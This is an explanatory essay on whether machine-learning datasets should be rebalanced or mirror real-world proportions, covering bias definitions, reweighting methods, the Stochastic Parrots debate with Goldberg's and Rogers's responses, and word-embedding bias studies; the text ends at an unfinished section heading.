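# Should datasets be rebalanced, or should they reflect the world as it is?

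## What a dataset's distribution is, and how the dispute arose

Machine-learning systems learn from examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have sorted into spam and everything else. A language model, which predicts text and can therefore generate it, learns from a far larger collection of ordinary writing. Whoever assembles the examples determines, deliberately or by default, how much of each kind to include, and researchers disagree about what the proportions should be. Some want them to match those in the world. Others want developers to change them deliberately, for instance so that a system works as well for a small group as for a large one, or repeats fewer stereotypes. Researchers have the same disagreement about the tests they use to compare systems.

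In the best-known exchange, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) called for carefully chosen and documented training text, and *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021) replied that a model of language may legitimately reflect language as people use it. Words like "biased" and "representative" have several meanings in this debate, which a small example helps to separate.

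### One hundred sentences about doctors

A dataset's *distribution* is how often each kind of case occurs in it. If a dataset contains 100 sentences about doctors, copied from web pages, and 70 are about men and 30 about women, its distribution by gender is 0.7 and 0.3. Sorting the same sentences by medical specialty or country would give a different distribution, so anyone who proposes balancing the data has to specify which feature to balance.

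The sentences are a *sample*, a part that stands in for a larger *target population*. The target population is the people, texts or situations that the dataset's makers want to describe. In this case it could be every sentence about doctors on the web, everything anyone says or writes about doctors, or the doctors themselves. If 70% of the web's sentences about doctors concern men, the sample matches the web exactly but may still misrepresent the profession. We can judge whether the 70% figure is right only after naming the population. Here, *natural data* means data whose proportions match those of a stated target population. A *base rate* is the share of a population that belongs to a given class, such as the share of posts that are hateful.

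Chance also adds some error. A random sample of 100 from a population with exactly 70% men will usually contain between 61 and 79 men. A larger sample reduces this error, but not the error from copying sentences from the wrong place.

Developers fit a model to *training data* and then check it on separate *test data*. A *benchmark* is a shared test of this kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a problem that specifies what the model must predict, a standard dataset with a training part and an evaluation part, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. With the doctor sentences, the problem might be to guess a missing pronoun, with 80 sentences for training, 20 for testing, and the share of correct guesses as the score.

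### Ways to change the proportions

*Rebalancing* means deliberately changing the proportions of groups, labels or features in a dataset. For example, there are several ways to make men and women count equally in a dataset's sentences about doctors.

| Method | What happens to the 100 sentences | Men and women afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more | Add 40 new sentences about women | 70 and 70 |
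| Filter out | Drop 40 sentences about men | 30 and 30 |
| Duplicate | Repeat sentences about women until there are 70 | 70 and 70, but only 30 different ones about women |
| Reweight | Count each sentence about a woman 1.67 times and each about a man 0.71 times | 50 and 50, by weight |
| Add altered copies | Swap the gendered words in every sentence and keep both versions | 100 and 100 |

Each group's weight is the size of the dataset divided by the product of the group's size and the number of groups, a formula from Kumar and Rose (2026), *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*. For the women that is 100 / (30 × 2), or 1.67. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, which here is 0.7 times the error on men plus 0.3 times the error on women. With the weights, each group's error counts for half.

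Kumar and Rose show that duplicating cases gives the same objective in expectation, and *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) proves that dropping cases and reweighting them lead to the same model if data are unlimited. Real datasets are limited, so the methods can give different results. Duplication leaves a model with the same 30 sentences about women, however often they recur, while filtering discards 40 of the 70 sentences about men. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports experiments on balancing the classes that a model had to tell apart. Without extensive tuning, duplicating and upweighting could leave accuracy on the worst-served group no better than no balancing. Dropping cases could help, but it was risky where the larger class contained a small minority. For example, if five of the 70 sentences about men concern gynaecologists, a random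 cut to 30 leaves about two of them.

Making altered copies, which researchers call counterfactual data augmentation, has different problems. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a variant that swaps the gendered words in each text with a probability of one half and keeps no duplicates, which would leave the example at 100 sentences, about 50 for each gender. According to the survey, the word lists used for swapping are often incomplete, and swapping can produce ungrammatical text. Swapping can also make a true sentence false, as when a sentence about the first woman to take a medical degree becomes one about a man. Developers can instead generate new cases, but Kumar and Rose warn that a model may then fit the noise in the synthetic examples.

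These methods don't have to aim at equal shares. Suppose that 55 of every 100 doctors in some country are men. Weights of 0.79 for the sentences about men and 1.5 for those about women would make the dataset match the profession. So a person who wants data to reflect the world may also have to rebalance it, and the two options in the title question aren't mutually exclusive. The literature sometimes blurs the difference between equal shares and representative ones. *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, describes the purpose of such methods as making training data "balanced and representative of the entire population". If "balanced" means equal shares, no dataset can be both when 55% of the profession are men.

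Developers of language models routinely change the proportions of their training data, often for reasons that have little to do with social groups. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually detailed figures for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, which uses a broad collection of text. Web pages made up 87% of the text the team gathered and 76% of the mix it used for training. Code rose from about 1.5% to 6.9%, and web pages about mathematics from under 0.4% to 2.6%, so that each page of mathematics appears about four and a half times on average. The team trained many small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which would do best on a set of test tasks.

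The report compares this mix with a "natural distribution", meaning the proportions in the team's own pool. But the team had already filtered the web portion from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, then removed duplicates to leave 9.7 billion. Selecting documents this way is *curation*, which is far from matching a stated population of texts. The term is wider than rebalancing, and Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, applies it to any choice about what a language dataset should include, whether the criterion is what people say, how they say it or who is speaking.

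### Three gaps behind the word "bias"

When people call a dataset biased, they may mean that the data differs from the world, that the world differs from how they think it should be, or that a model's output differs from the data. We can keep the example of the invented country where 55% of doctors are men, and assume that someone gathered the 100 sentences to describe those doctors.

The data then have 70 men where the world has 55. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, call this *statistical bias*, a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it currently is. It can come from sampling. A bank knows about repayment only for the people it lent to, so a model built on its records rests on a selected group. It can also come from measurement. Bank records leave out loans that people repaid informally, and so understate how reliably some immigrant communities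 have repaid. In the doctors example, web authors may write more about men, or a program that guesses gender from first names may get some of them wrong. Whether such a mismatch exists is a *descriptive question*, one about how things are, and a good count of the country's doctors would answer it.

Whether 55 is an acceptable number is a *normative question*, a question about how things should be, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about it. Mitchell and colleagues use the term *societal bias* for objectionable features of the world that are recorded correctly in data. Their example is a lender with accurate and representative figures on applicants' incomes, in a society that systematically pays women less. Better sampling would not remove the pay gap from the data, because the sample is already representative, and a policy based on those figures may help perpetuate the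 gap.

Societal and statistical bias can reinforce each other. Where police patrol people of colour more heavily, arrest records become a distorted measure of crime, so a societal bias produces a statistical one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of crime, free of statistical bias, would leave a normative objection, because crime rates reflect unequal social structures and bias affects even how crime is defined.

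A model can show a stronger group difference than its training data contain, which is called *bias amplification*. One simple cause is the way software chooses words from the model's probabilities, which can amplify bias even when the data have no flaws. Suppose a model estimates the probability of "he" after "the doctor said that" at 0.7, the same as in its training sentences. If the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, about 70 of 100 completions will contain "he". If it always takes the most probable word, all 100 will. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) describes amplification as a frequent problem in language models.

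Goldberg framed the choice as one between "the data as it is, or the world as we believe it should be". That wording omits the world as it is, which may differ from both. A reader commenting under Goldberg's text as DeNeutoy raised two points it leaves out, doubting both that raw web text represents how people use language and that a model would reproduce the frequencies in its training text.

### Why training and testing need separate answers

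Training data are a means to an end. If a strange mixture yields a better model, there is little more to say against the mixture as such, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* puts the convention bluntly: "Anything goes on the training set." A test set has to measure something. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the score as an average over the test cases,

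R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ one of the n inputs, yᵢ the correct answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong one. The score serves as an estimate of the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over an endless supply of new cases from the same distribution. For the estimate to hold, the test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. All three conditions can hold while the distribution is nothing like the one that the model will meet in use.

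A model that guesses the pronoun correctly in 90% of sentences about men and 60% of sentences about women would score 81% on a test with the 70/30 split of the web sentences, 76.5% on one that matches the invented country's doctors, and 75% on an evenly divided one. All three scores are correct, but they describe the same model's performance on different populations.

The training data therefore doesn't have to have the same proportions as the test data. A developer building a filter for a site where 2% of posts are hateful might well train it on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, so that it has enough examples of each. To find out how many harmless posts the filter would flag on that site, the developer needs a test set in which 2% of posts are hateful, or a way of adjusting the score to that rate. Kumar and Rose cite several earlier studies in which oversampling a rare outcome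 led models to overestimate its likelihood. An evenly split test set could hide that error, because half of its posts really are hateful.

The reverse arrangement can also be useful. In simulations for their work on predicting deaths among heart-failure patients, Kumar and Rose trained models on 5,000 cases in which one of two groups could be scarce, both with and without rebalancing. They tested all the models on 6,000 cases divided equally between the groups. An even split helps when the aim is to see how well a model serves each group.

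Common practice makes it easy to miss that there are two decisions to make. As Rogers describes it, researchers in language processing have mostly split a single collection at random into training and test portions, so both have the same distribution. If the collection has too many men in it, both portions do too, and the excess doesn't show in the overall test score.

### The chronology, 2020–2021

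Linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, Google ethical AI co-lead Timnit Gebru and their colleagues submitted a draft of the Stochastic Parrots paper for a conference deadline of 7 October 2020. Bender recounts in the talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022) that in late November Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru left Google on 2 December. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that she said the company had forced her out, while Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, wrote that the paper had not met the company's bar for publication and that she had said she would resign unless it met certain conditions.

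Criticism began before the paper was out. Michael Lissack's preprint, *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared on 11 January 2021 and responded to the draft, some of whose authors were still unnamed. The final version was due on 22 January. Goldberg had read an earlier draft and thought the final version much improved. He posted his criticism of it on 23 January and added clarifications the next day, after exchanges with Gebru and others on Twitter.

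The paper was formally published in March 2021, at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, with four named authors. Bender says the co-authors affiliated with Google were still not allowed to be listed. In May, Rogers, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, published a position paper that collected the arguments for and against curating language data and replied to the objections one by one.

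## The case for curating training data

By 2021 developers of language models took most of their text from the web, but the size of such a collection does not guarantee that it covers almost every kind of speaker. Rogers argued that anything less than all human speech and writing is a sample, and that nobody is likely ever to collect all of it, for ethical, legal and practical reasons. This was a reply to an anonymous reviewer of Rogers's position paper, who had claimed that the training sets were no longer samples but "the entire data universe". Bender and colleagues had argued more specifically that web text leans towards the outlook of the groups that already hold most power in a society, which they call the hegemonic viewpoint.

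### How web text loses people

One argument for curating training data is based on four stages that determine which text ends up in a dataset: who is online, who stays on a platform, which pages a crawler reaches, and which pages pass the filter.

Internet access is uneven, so young people and people in developed countries write a disproportionate share of the web. The users of some sites are even less representative. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Bender and colleagues report that 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. They also cite surveys in which women and girls made up only 8.8–15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Both gender imbalances persist. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) puts the share of editors worldwide who identify as women at 14%, and in November 2025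 Pew Research Center still found American men more likely than women to use Reddit.

Some people who get online later leave, or moderators remove them. Bender and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of Twitter that documents several cases in which the platform suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent them. Those who feel unwelcome may set up their own sites, but crawlers, which find pages by following links, may miss them. The paper's example is a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination and whose blogs have fewer links in and out than others do.

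The last stage is filtering. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out the web documents that most resembled Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Reddit users' preferences, which had directly determined GPT-2's data, thus became part of the standard for judging a much larger body of text. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier reportedly removed unintelligible pages, but nobody measured what else it removed. Another dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes every page containing any of about 400 words. Most of these relate to sex, and a handful are racial slurs or terms linked to white supremacy. The list includes "twink", gay slang for a slim young man, so the filter also discards pages from sites that LGBTQ people built for themselves.

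Small losses at each stage can compound. Suppose two groups each make up half of a population, and at each of the four stages text from the second group is 80% as likely to get through as text from the first. The second group's share of the final dataset is then 0.8⁴ / (1 + 0.8⁴), or about 29%. Making the crawl a hundred times larger would not change that share. But the result depends on every stage favouring the same group. If the filter instead favoured the second group by a ratio of 1.25, that group's share would be about 39%. The 400-word list might favour some groups in this way, since it removes some racist pages as well as LGBTQ ones, but both effects would have to be measured to know which is larger.

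Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are overrepresented in British and American English training data relative to "their prevalence in the general population". To prove this, they would need each view's share of the population and its share of the text, and they give neither. They infer views largely from demographics, which is risky. In the 2016 survey behind their Reddit figures, Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, 71% of the users who got news there were men and 59% were under 30, compared with 49% and 22% of all US adults. But 47% of these users also called themselves liberal, about twice the national share, and only 13% called themselves conservative. The survey doesn't refute the claim, since liberals can hold misogynistic views and a few users may post most of the links, but it does show that a count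 of young men can't establish it. Also, GPT-2's dataset consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, so the survey describes the people who selected the text, not necessarily those who wrote it.

Bender and colleagues also cite a more direct check, in which researchers examined GPT-2's training data and found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. These made up roughly 3.4% and 0.8% of the dataset's approximately 8 million documents. The dataset clearly included objectionable material, but without a comparable figure for the population, we can't say whether such material was overrepresented.

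### Misdescription and harm

The paper gives two reasons for wanting other data, and they require different fixes. One is that web text misrepresents the population. Anyone who thinks data should reflect the world as it is has good reason to accept this argument. It supports looking for the speakers who are missing, and it counts against calling a model general-purpose when its training text was collected through Reddit. Rogers reads the paper this way, as a demand that people use a dataset only for what it represents. The argument doesn't apply when the target population is Reddit or the web. It also gives no reason to change data that already represents the population accurately. If a tenth of the population holds a racist view, a sample in which a tenth of the speakers express it meets this standard.

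The other reason is to prevent harm, which even a perfectly accurate sample could cause. People's language carries their prejudices, often in ways that no word list would catch. A writer can refer to women doctors as if doctors were men by definition, or call a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", which makes her sound childish. A model trained on such writing picks up the associations and repeats or amplifies them. Some readers belong to the group being insulted and are harmed directly. Others acquire a stereotype, or have an old one strengthened, and may go on to discriminate. Some of the new text ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train the next model. Harm can also occur when nobody reads the output. For example, if an employer's software uses the model to sort job applications, the same associations could keep people from being hired without the employer or the applicants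 noticing.

All of these steps can happen even when the training data is accurate. If most people in a country talk about doctors as men by default, an exact sample of their speech will teach a model to do so too. Bender and colleagues had experimental support for the early steps. One team had found that BERT, a Google language model, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and another had shown that models like GPT-3 could produce abusive text from harmless prompts. They support the later steps with general research on microaggressions, stereotype threat and discrimination. This research makes the harm plausible but doesn't show how much of it a model's output causes.

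In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) distinguished the two problems. Their "representational bias", a gap between the true distribution and what people have digitised, is a form of statistical bias, and their "historical bias" is close to societal bias, as in the lack of women presidents in many countries. Suppose 10% of a population is hostile to some minority and 15% of the relevant web pages express that hostility. The misdescription argument supports reducing the 15% to 10%. The harm argument supports going below 10% but doesn't establish how far.

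The harm argument also depends on how people use the model. It is strong for a system that writes to the public, and much weaker for one that a linguist uses to study prejudice. Bender and colleagues treat speech recognition as a special case, because better language models can improve captions for deaf people. They suggest finding other ways to improve speech recognition, or keeping the models for that purpose while guarding against misuse, perhaps by watermarking generated text or through regulation. Goldberg's defence of modelling language as people use it responds to the harm argument but not to the first argument.

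Even where the harm is real, changing the data may not be the best remedy, since a developer could train on everything and screen the output. Bender and colleagues doubt that anyone can find all the problems after training. Auditors rely on automatic scores for sentiment or toxicity, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, has rated sentences as more toxic when they mention marginalised groups. Auditors must also know beforehand which groups to check, and they usually start from categories in US law. Some definitions are disputed. Men and women, for example, differ significantly over what counts as sexual harassment online. These are good reasons to distrust a model even if it has passed a bias test. But people choosing training data face the same difficulty, because they also need to know which groups matter and what counts as abuse.

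### Value-lock and documentation debt

Data that were accurate when collected can become inaccurate. Bender and colleagues use the term *value-lock* for the risk that technology built on language models fixes in place "older, less-inclusive understandings" that society has begun to abandon. Social movements change how people write. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and created or updated articles about earlier cases. A model trained on an old copy of Wikipedia would have missed those changes. Movements that the press ignores may never enter the data, and Bender and colleagues note that news outlets tend to cover violent protests rather than peaceful ones.

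"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" doubted, based on costs in 2021, that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. More frequent retraining would solve only part of the problem. If a dataset had equal amounts of text from each of the last ten years, and all writers switched from one term to another at the start of the tenth, the new term would account for only 10% of the uses in the data, even though everybody now uses it. This would be true even for a model trained today. To reflect present usage, the developer would have to give recent text more weight, which is rebalancing for the sake of accuracy.

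Value-lock works in either direction. If public language became less inclusive, an old dataset would preserve the more inclusive usage, and Bender and colleagues presumably would not regret that. Their objection therefore combines a descriptive claim, that the data are out of date, with a normative claim about which changes are improvements.

Developers incur *documentation debt* when they collect a dataset without documenting it and it grows too large to document afterwards. Google trained BERT on 16 gigabytes of text in 2018, and by 2021 it was training a model on 745 gigabytes. If nobody knows what such a dataset contains, nobody can trace a fault in the model to its source or hold anyone responsible for it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more data than that budget can cover.

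Developers and researchers can supply at least some of the missing documentation later. Rogers mentions two papers that appeared within months, one documenting the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus and the other BookCorpus, a collection of books often used for training. It is also unclear how much a developer must record to satisfy the rule. The Olmo 3 team, for example, published how many web documents it had before and after filtering, but such counts don't identify the writers. Even complete and honest documentation doesn't make a dataset less lopsided, although it helps users notice the imbalance.

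### What Bender and colleagues recommend

Bender and colleagues want developers to choose what goes into a dataset, rather than scrape whatever is easy to get and then try to filter out the dangerous parts. They recommend seeking out communities that are underrepresented online. Their model is the movement to decolonise education, which turned to oral history because colonial views dominate the written record. They also want developers to record why they chose their data, who is likely to use the model, and whom its errors or misuse could hurt. Before starting, developers could hold a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the project has failed and work backwards to possible causes. They could also consult panels of people with relevant experience.

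The paper proposes a form of rebalancing, since adding text from missing communities would change the proportions of the data, but it sets no quotas and describes no ideal distribution. It does not require men and women, or any other groups, to supply equal amounts of text. A developer who followed every recommendation would still have to decide whether rural speakers, for instance, should supply 5% of the text or 20%. The paper also does not call for removing everything offensive. It objects to the 400-word list because crude deletion silences some of the people whom the filter might be thought to protect. The paper reports no experiment that compares a model trained on curated text with one trained on an ordinary crawl, so its case rests on the faults of existing data, and the benefits of the alternative remain a prediction.

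Later statements keep to the same themes. The 2023 *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, responds to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the criticism of size to ImageNet, a collection of images, and argues that researchers have wrongly taken a dataset's scale as a sign that a system trained on it has general abilities.

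### Archives as a model

Bender and colleagues cite Jo and Gebru on what careful collection involves. Jo and Gebru compare machine learning with the work of archivists, who have for centuries had to choose what to keep. They place collecting practices on a scale from *laissez-faire*, such as crawling the web, to *interventionist*, such as an archive whose staff assess each source. They add that no point on the scale is best in all cases.

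An interventionist archive starts from a mission statement. The Schlesinger Library's, for example, is to document women's lives, and its staff look for material that does so. Staff also follow a more specific policy on what to collect and where to look. Curators appraise each source for relevance, authenticity and rarity, and record their decisions so that later users can find out what the archive rejected as well as what it holds. Machine-learning researchers have more often started from whatever source was available than from a mission.

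Jo and Gebru apply this to WebText, the 40 gigabytes of Reddit-linked pages behind GPT-2. OpenAI used few selection rules. A link needed at least three net upvotes, and OpenAI excluded Wikipedia and forums with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content. Jo and Gebru draft a mission statement that sets out these rules and limits the dataset to research. They then sketch a companion dataset of American English from people who seldom write online. Its collectors would seek out older speakers, women, rural residents, immigrant neighbourhoods and areas with poor internet access, using community archives, recorded interviews and kits that people could fill in themselves. This is a remedy for misdescription, since the aim is to cover the English that Americans actually speak.

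They want such data collected before any weighting or balancing, because weights can increase a group's influence only if the group is in the data.

The obvious difficulty is scale, which Jo and Gebru acknowledge. The companion would need 10 gigabytes of text to make up a fifth of a combined dataset with WebText. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes, so interviews alone would have to total around 200,000 hours. Community archives might already hold part of that, and a developer could count each interview several times, though this would repeat the same few voices. Jo and Gebru suggest that institutions share the costs, as libraries do. That might be enough for a dataset of WebText's size, but it is harder to imagine it working for one twenty times as large.

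People may also have good reasons to stay out of a dataset. Jo and Gebru observe that social stigma discourages women in the United Arab Emirates from photographing their faces, so these women are underrepresented in photographs. Collecting more pictures would make the dataset match the population more closely, but possibly against the women's wishes. Face recognition can also expose a group to anyone who wants to target it. Jo and Gebru therefore treat consent as a separate requirement and point to Mukurtu, a system in which indigenous communities label their own material and control who sees it.

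Selective collecting gives power to the people who choose the data, and outside groups may try to influence their choices. Jo and Gebru reply that using several layers of reviewers, audited by governance bodies, spreads this power more widely than leaving a dataset to a lone engineer. The comparison with ordinary practice at the time is fair, but a committee of similar people could still agree on the same omissions.

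### Is curation unavoidable?

Rogers gave other reasons for curation that have little to do with social groups. One is privacy, because GPT-2 could reproduce private people's contact details that appeared on only a few web pages. Another is that some features of language are too rare in ordinary text for a model to learn. In one experiment, RoBERTa, a descendant of BERT, learned English irregular verbs from fewer than 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but after 30 billion it still handled "islands" poorly. These are phrases from which English grammar doesn't let a speaker move a question word. Developers also don't always want natural proportions. According to Rogers, most questions in daily life are about the time and the weather, so a question-answering system trained on a faithful sample of them would learn little of use.

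Rogers's main argument is that developers can't avoid curating. There is no "language in general", only the language of particular people, and a sample from London would be a poor guide to British English. A researcher who uses whatever text is easiest to get still chooses whose language the model will learn. That choice also affects people, because they learn language partly from the patterns they encounter, and GPT-3 was already generating 4.5 billion words a day in 2021. Systems that work better for some ways of speaking may encourage people to speak in those ways, and systems that grade essays or process applications can affect speakers' lives. Rogers concludes that data will change the world in any case, and that developers can only decide how much thought to put into it.

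The first part of this is hard to deny, and it shows that even a convenience sample needs a defence. But it succeeds partly because Rogers defines curation so broadly. If every way of obtaining a dataset is curation, then the fact that curation is unavoidable can't favour one dataset over another. A team that draws a careful random sample from a stated population and a team that removes every sexist sentence have both curated their data. Rogers's own example of good practice, the British National Corpus, took painstaking selection and long negotiations with publishers to represent the language as people used it, so more thought may well lead a developer to natural data.

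The claim about influence on people is less secure. Studies of language learning show that frequency matters, but the evidence Rogers cites for synthetic text is its volume, which does not show who reads it or how much it changes their speech. It is also uncertain whether the argument favors curation. Rogers writes that any mismatch between a system's language and its users' language will have some effect on the world. If mismatch is the cause, a developer who wants to influence people as little as possible has a reason to match the users' language closely.

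Rogers concedes that neither linguistics nor social science can supply one correct set of choices. Discrimination by skin tone, for example, concerns race in the United States, but in India skin tone is a proxy for ethnicity, caste and class, so categories that suit one country may misdescribe the other. Rogers proposes that developers state whom a dataset represents and for what purpose, and they could revise their policies as the communities that use a system respond. Under this approach, a convenience sample and a deliberately unprejudiced corpus can both be legitimate. People could then choose a system whose data suit them, if more than one is available. When an employer or a government office picks the system, the people assessed with it can read the documentation but cannot choose a different system.

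## The case for modelling language as it is used

Goldberg agreed with most of the Stochastic Parrots paper, including its account of the problems with training data, but he thought it was wrong to blame size. He argued that a small model trained on bad text can be just as racist or sexist as a large one. When Gebru answered on social media that "size" included the size of the dataset, he replied that the paper shows only that a large dataset isn't necessarily a good one. He saw no reason to expect a large collection of high-quality text to be worse than a small one.

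The other half of his criticism concerns what training data should contain. In his view, the paper presents one opinion about how a language model should behave as if there were no other. He wanted it to at least acknowledge that a model could reflect language as people use it or the language its makers would prefer, and that either could be right for some purposes.

### Slurs, historians and novelists

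Goldberg asks readers to imagine a model trained on text without slurs or swear words. It would be a poor model of English, which has plenty of both, and it would be useless for moderating a website because it would not recognise abusive posts.

This is a good argument against removing slurs altogether, but not for keeping them at their natural frequency. A model needs enough examples of a slur to learn how people use it, and that number has no particular connection with how common the slur is. A developer could also supply the examples later, when adapting the model for moderation, so Goldberg's argument also depends on early exposure working better. Researchers have since tested this by keeping or adding toxic text in pretraining. Bender and colleagues, who objected to the 400-word blocklist, weren't asking for a model without slurs either.

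Proportions matter much more to scholars. Goldberg mentions people who compare texts from different sources, study political discourse, or investigate past societies through their writing. For them, phrases like "woman doctors" and "both genders" are evidence. Suppose a historian trains one model on newspapers from the 1950s and another on newspapers from the 1990s, to compare how journalists wrote about women in medicine. If someone has swapped the gendered words in half the sentences, the two models may show no difference even if the journalists' writing changed.

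Scholars in these fields also worry about such models. Klein, in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, asks how anyone can go forward with them given the evidence of how biased and incomplete they are. A historian can accept that they are incomplete and still want the text left unaltered. Part of a historian's job is to find out whose writing is missing from a newspaper archive, and altering the surviving articles would make that harder.

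Goldberg's remaining example is fiction. Charles Bukowski wrote misogynist stories, J. D. Salinger used "fuck" and the Wu-Tang Clan's lyrics contain the n-word. Goldberg asks why a model that imitates these genres shouldn't do the same. DeNeutoy, who doubted that models reproduce the frequencies in their training text, found this unconvincing. That is a fair objection to calling the imitation faithful, but a novelist may still want a bigoted character to sound like one.

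### Filtering the output

Goldberg accepts that such language is inappropriate in many settings, perhaps most, but he doubts that the language model is the right place to prevent it. He prefers to decide case by case in the applications built on the model. A company might use one model in a tutor for children, a moderation tool and an assistant for screenwriters. The tutor should never produce slurs, the moderation tool has to recognise them, and a screenwriter may want a character to say one. Leaving slurs out of the training data would suit the tutor but damage the other two applications. If they are kept in, the tutor's developers must add a filter, and children will see any slurs it misses.

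Jacob Buckman's blog post *Fair ML Tools Require Problematic ML Models* (2021) is on the same side of the debate. According to Rogers, Buckman and Goldberg similarly suggest that instead of filtering hate speech out of the training data, developers could use it to build a representation of what they don't want, and then identify and remove such material as the model generates text. For example, a system could draft several replies and discard any that match what it has learned about abuse. On this view, the system can avoid abuse only because some part of it has learned what abuse looks like.

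Rogers answers that only experiments can settle whether filtering works better than curation, and that developers could do both. She also points out that a filter saves less work than it seems to. To test whether it catches abuse, someone has to define abuse, collect examples for a test set and make sure none of them were in the training data. This is a large part of the work of designing a training set.

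Filtering also leaves open the political question Goldberg raises of who decides what counts as a slur or a microaggression. Different groups have different ideas of how the world should be, and he describes the paper's as "very much north-american and left-leaning". The developers of the children's tutor need a list of forbidden expressions too, and theirs will be no less political. But with filtering, different applications can use different lists, and developers can change a list without retraining the model. Rogers shares the worry about imposing one set of values on everyone, and sees a real danger of it when companies deploy systems widely without disclosing their data choices. That danger exists whether or not the company has curated its data.

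### Word associations and employment figures

Researchers had made a similar case five years earlier about *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. An algorithm calculates the vectors from a large body of text, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), used ready-made vectors of about 300 numbers per word, which the makers had derived from 840 billion words and symbols of web text. They scored how strongly each occupation leaned towards women:

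s(w, A, B) = [mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)] / σ

Here w is the occupation, A is a list of eight female words such as "woman" and "she", and B is a matching list of male words. The cosine, cos, is higher for words that people use in more similar ways. σ is the standard deviation of w's cosines with all 16 words. If "nurse" had an average cosine of 0.40 with the female words and 0.30 with the male ones, and σ were 0.06, its score would be about 1.7.

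Across 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job according to US labour statistics for 2015. For first names that both men and women have, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84. The same vectors reproduced results from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and male names were closer than female names to words about careers. Ordinary web text had therefore given the vectors both useful information about employment and a racial prejudice.

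*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), concludes that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". The association between nursing and women would be harmful in software that assesses job applicants, but a researcher studying old job advertisements might need it to infer whether men or women did the work. The draft also argues that nobody can give an algorithm a fixed definition of prejudice, because societies disagree about it and their views change. The researchers had found that the vectors reproduced the greater stigma people attach to mental illness than to physical illness, and asked who should decide whether to correct this.

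The draft's preferred remedy is to leave the representation of language alone and control what a system does with it. People can have an implicit association and still choose to act fairly, and the draft proposes giving machines a similar ability. *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a post about the draft on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, describes this as a separate component for mitigating prejudice. Goldberg later proposed a similar approach for language models.

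The post also claims that removing bias "necessarily harms meaning". Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist, questioned this in the comments. He argued that doctors may usually be men, but being male is not part of what "doctor" means. Bryson replied that a term's meaning is just the expectations people have for its use, but allowed that "all bias is meaning" might go too far. Whoever is right, making "doctor" equally close to "he" and "she" removes some information about who works as a doctor.

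In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) made this kind of change to words such as "nurse". The share of generated analogies that most raters judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, and scores on three standard tests barely changed. Those tests covered word similarity and analogies, so they would not have detected the loss of employment information. The team accepted that the original associations might hold useful statistics for some applications, but recommended the altered vectors wherever possible because of the risk of amplifying stereotypes. The disagreement with Caliskan's team is largely about which version should be the default. The 2017 article by Caliskan's team is milder than the draft and describes the two projects as complementary.

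The employment result's correlation of 0.90 means that jobs with more women tend to have higher scores, but it doesn't mean that the text contains the right percentages. Text may also reflect other subjects less accurately than jobs. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that people mention heads more often than kidneys, although kidneys are no rarer. It also criticises studies in this field for using short word lists and omitting neutral words as a comparison. The test on careers and names, for instance, used only eight words or names per list.

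In the draft, Caliskan's team also suggests curating training text, using its own measures to find text with as little prejudice as possible. This is in some tension with the argument about lost information, since text chosen for showing no link between women and nursing would also reveal less about who works as a nurse.

### What "the data as it is" can mean

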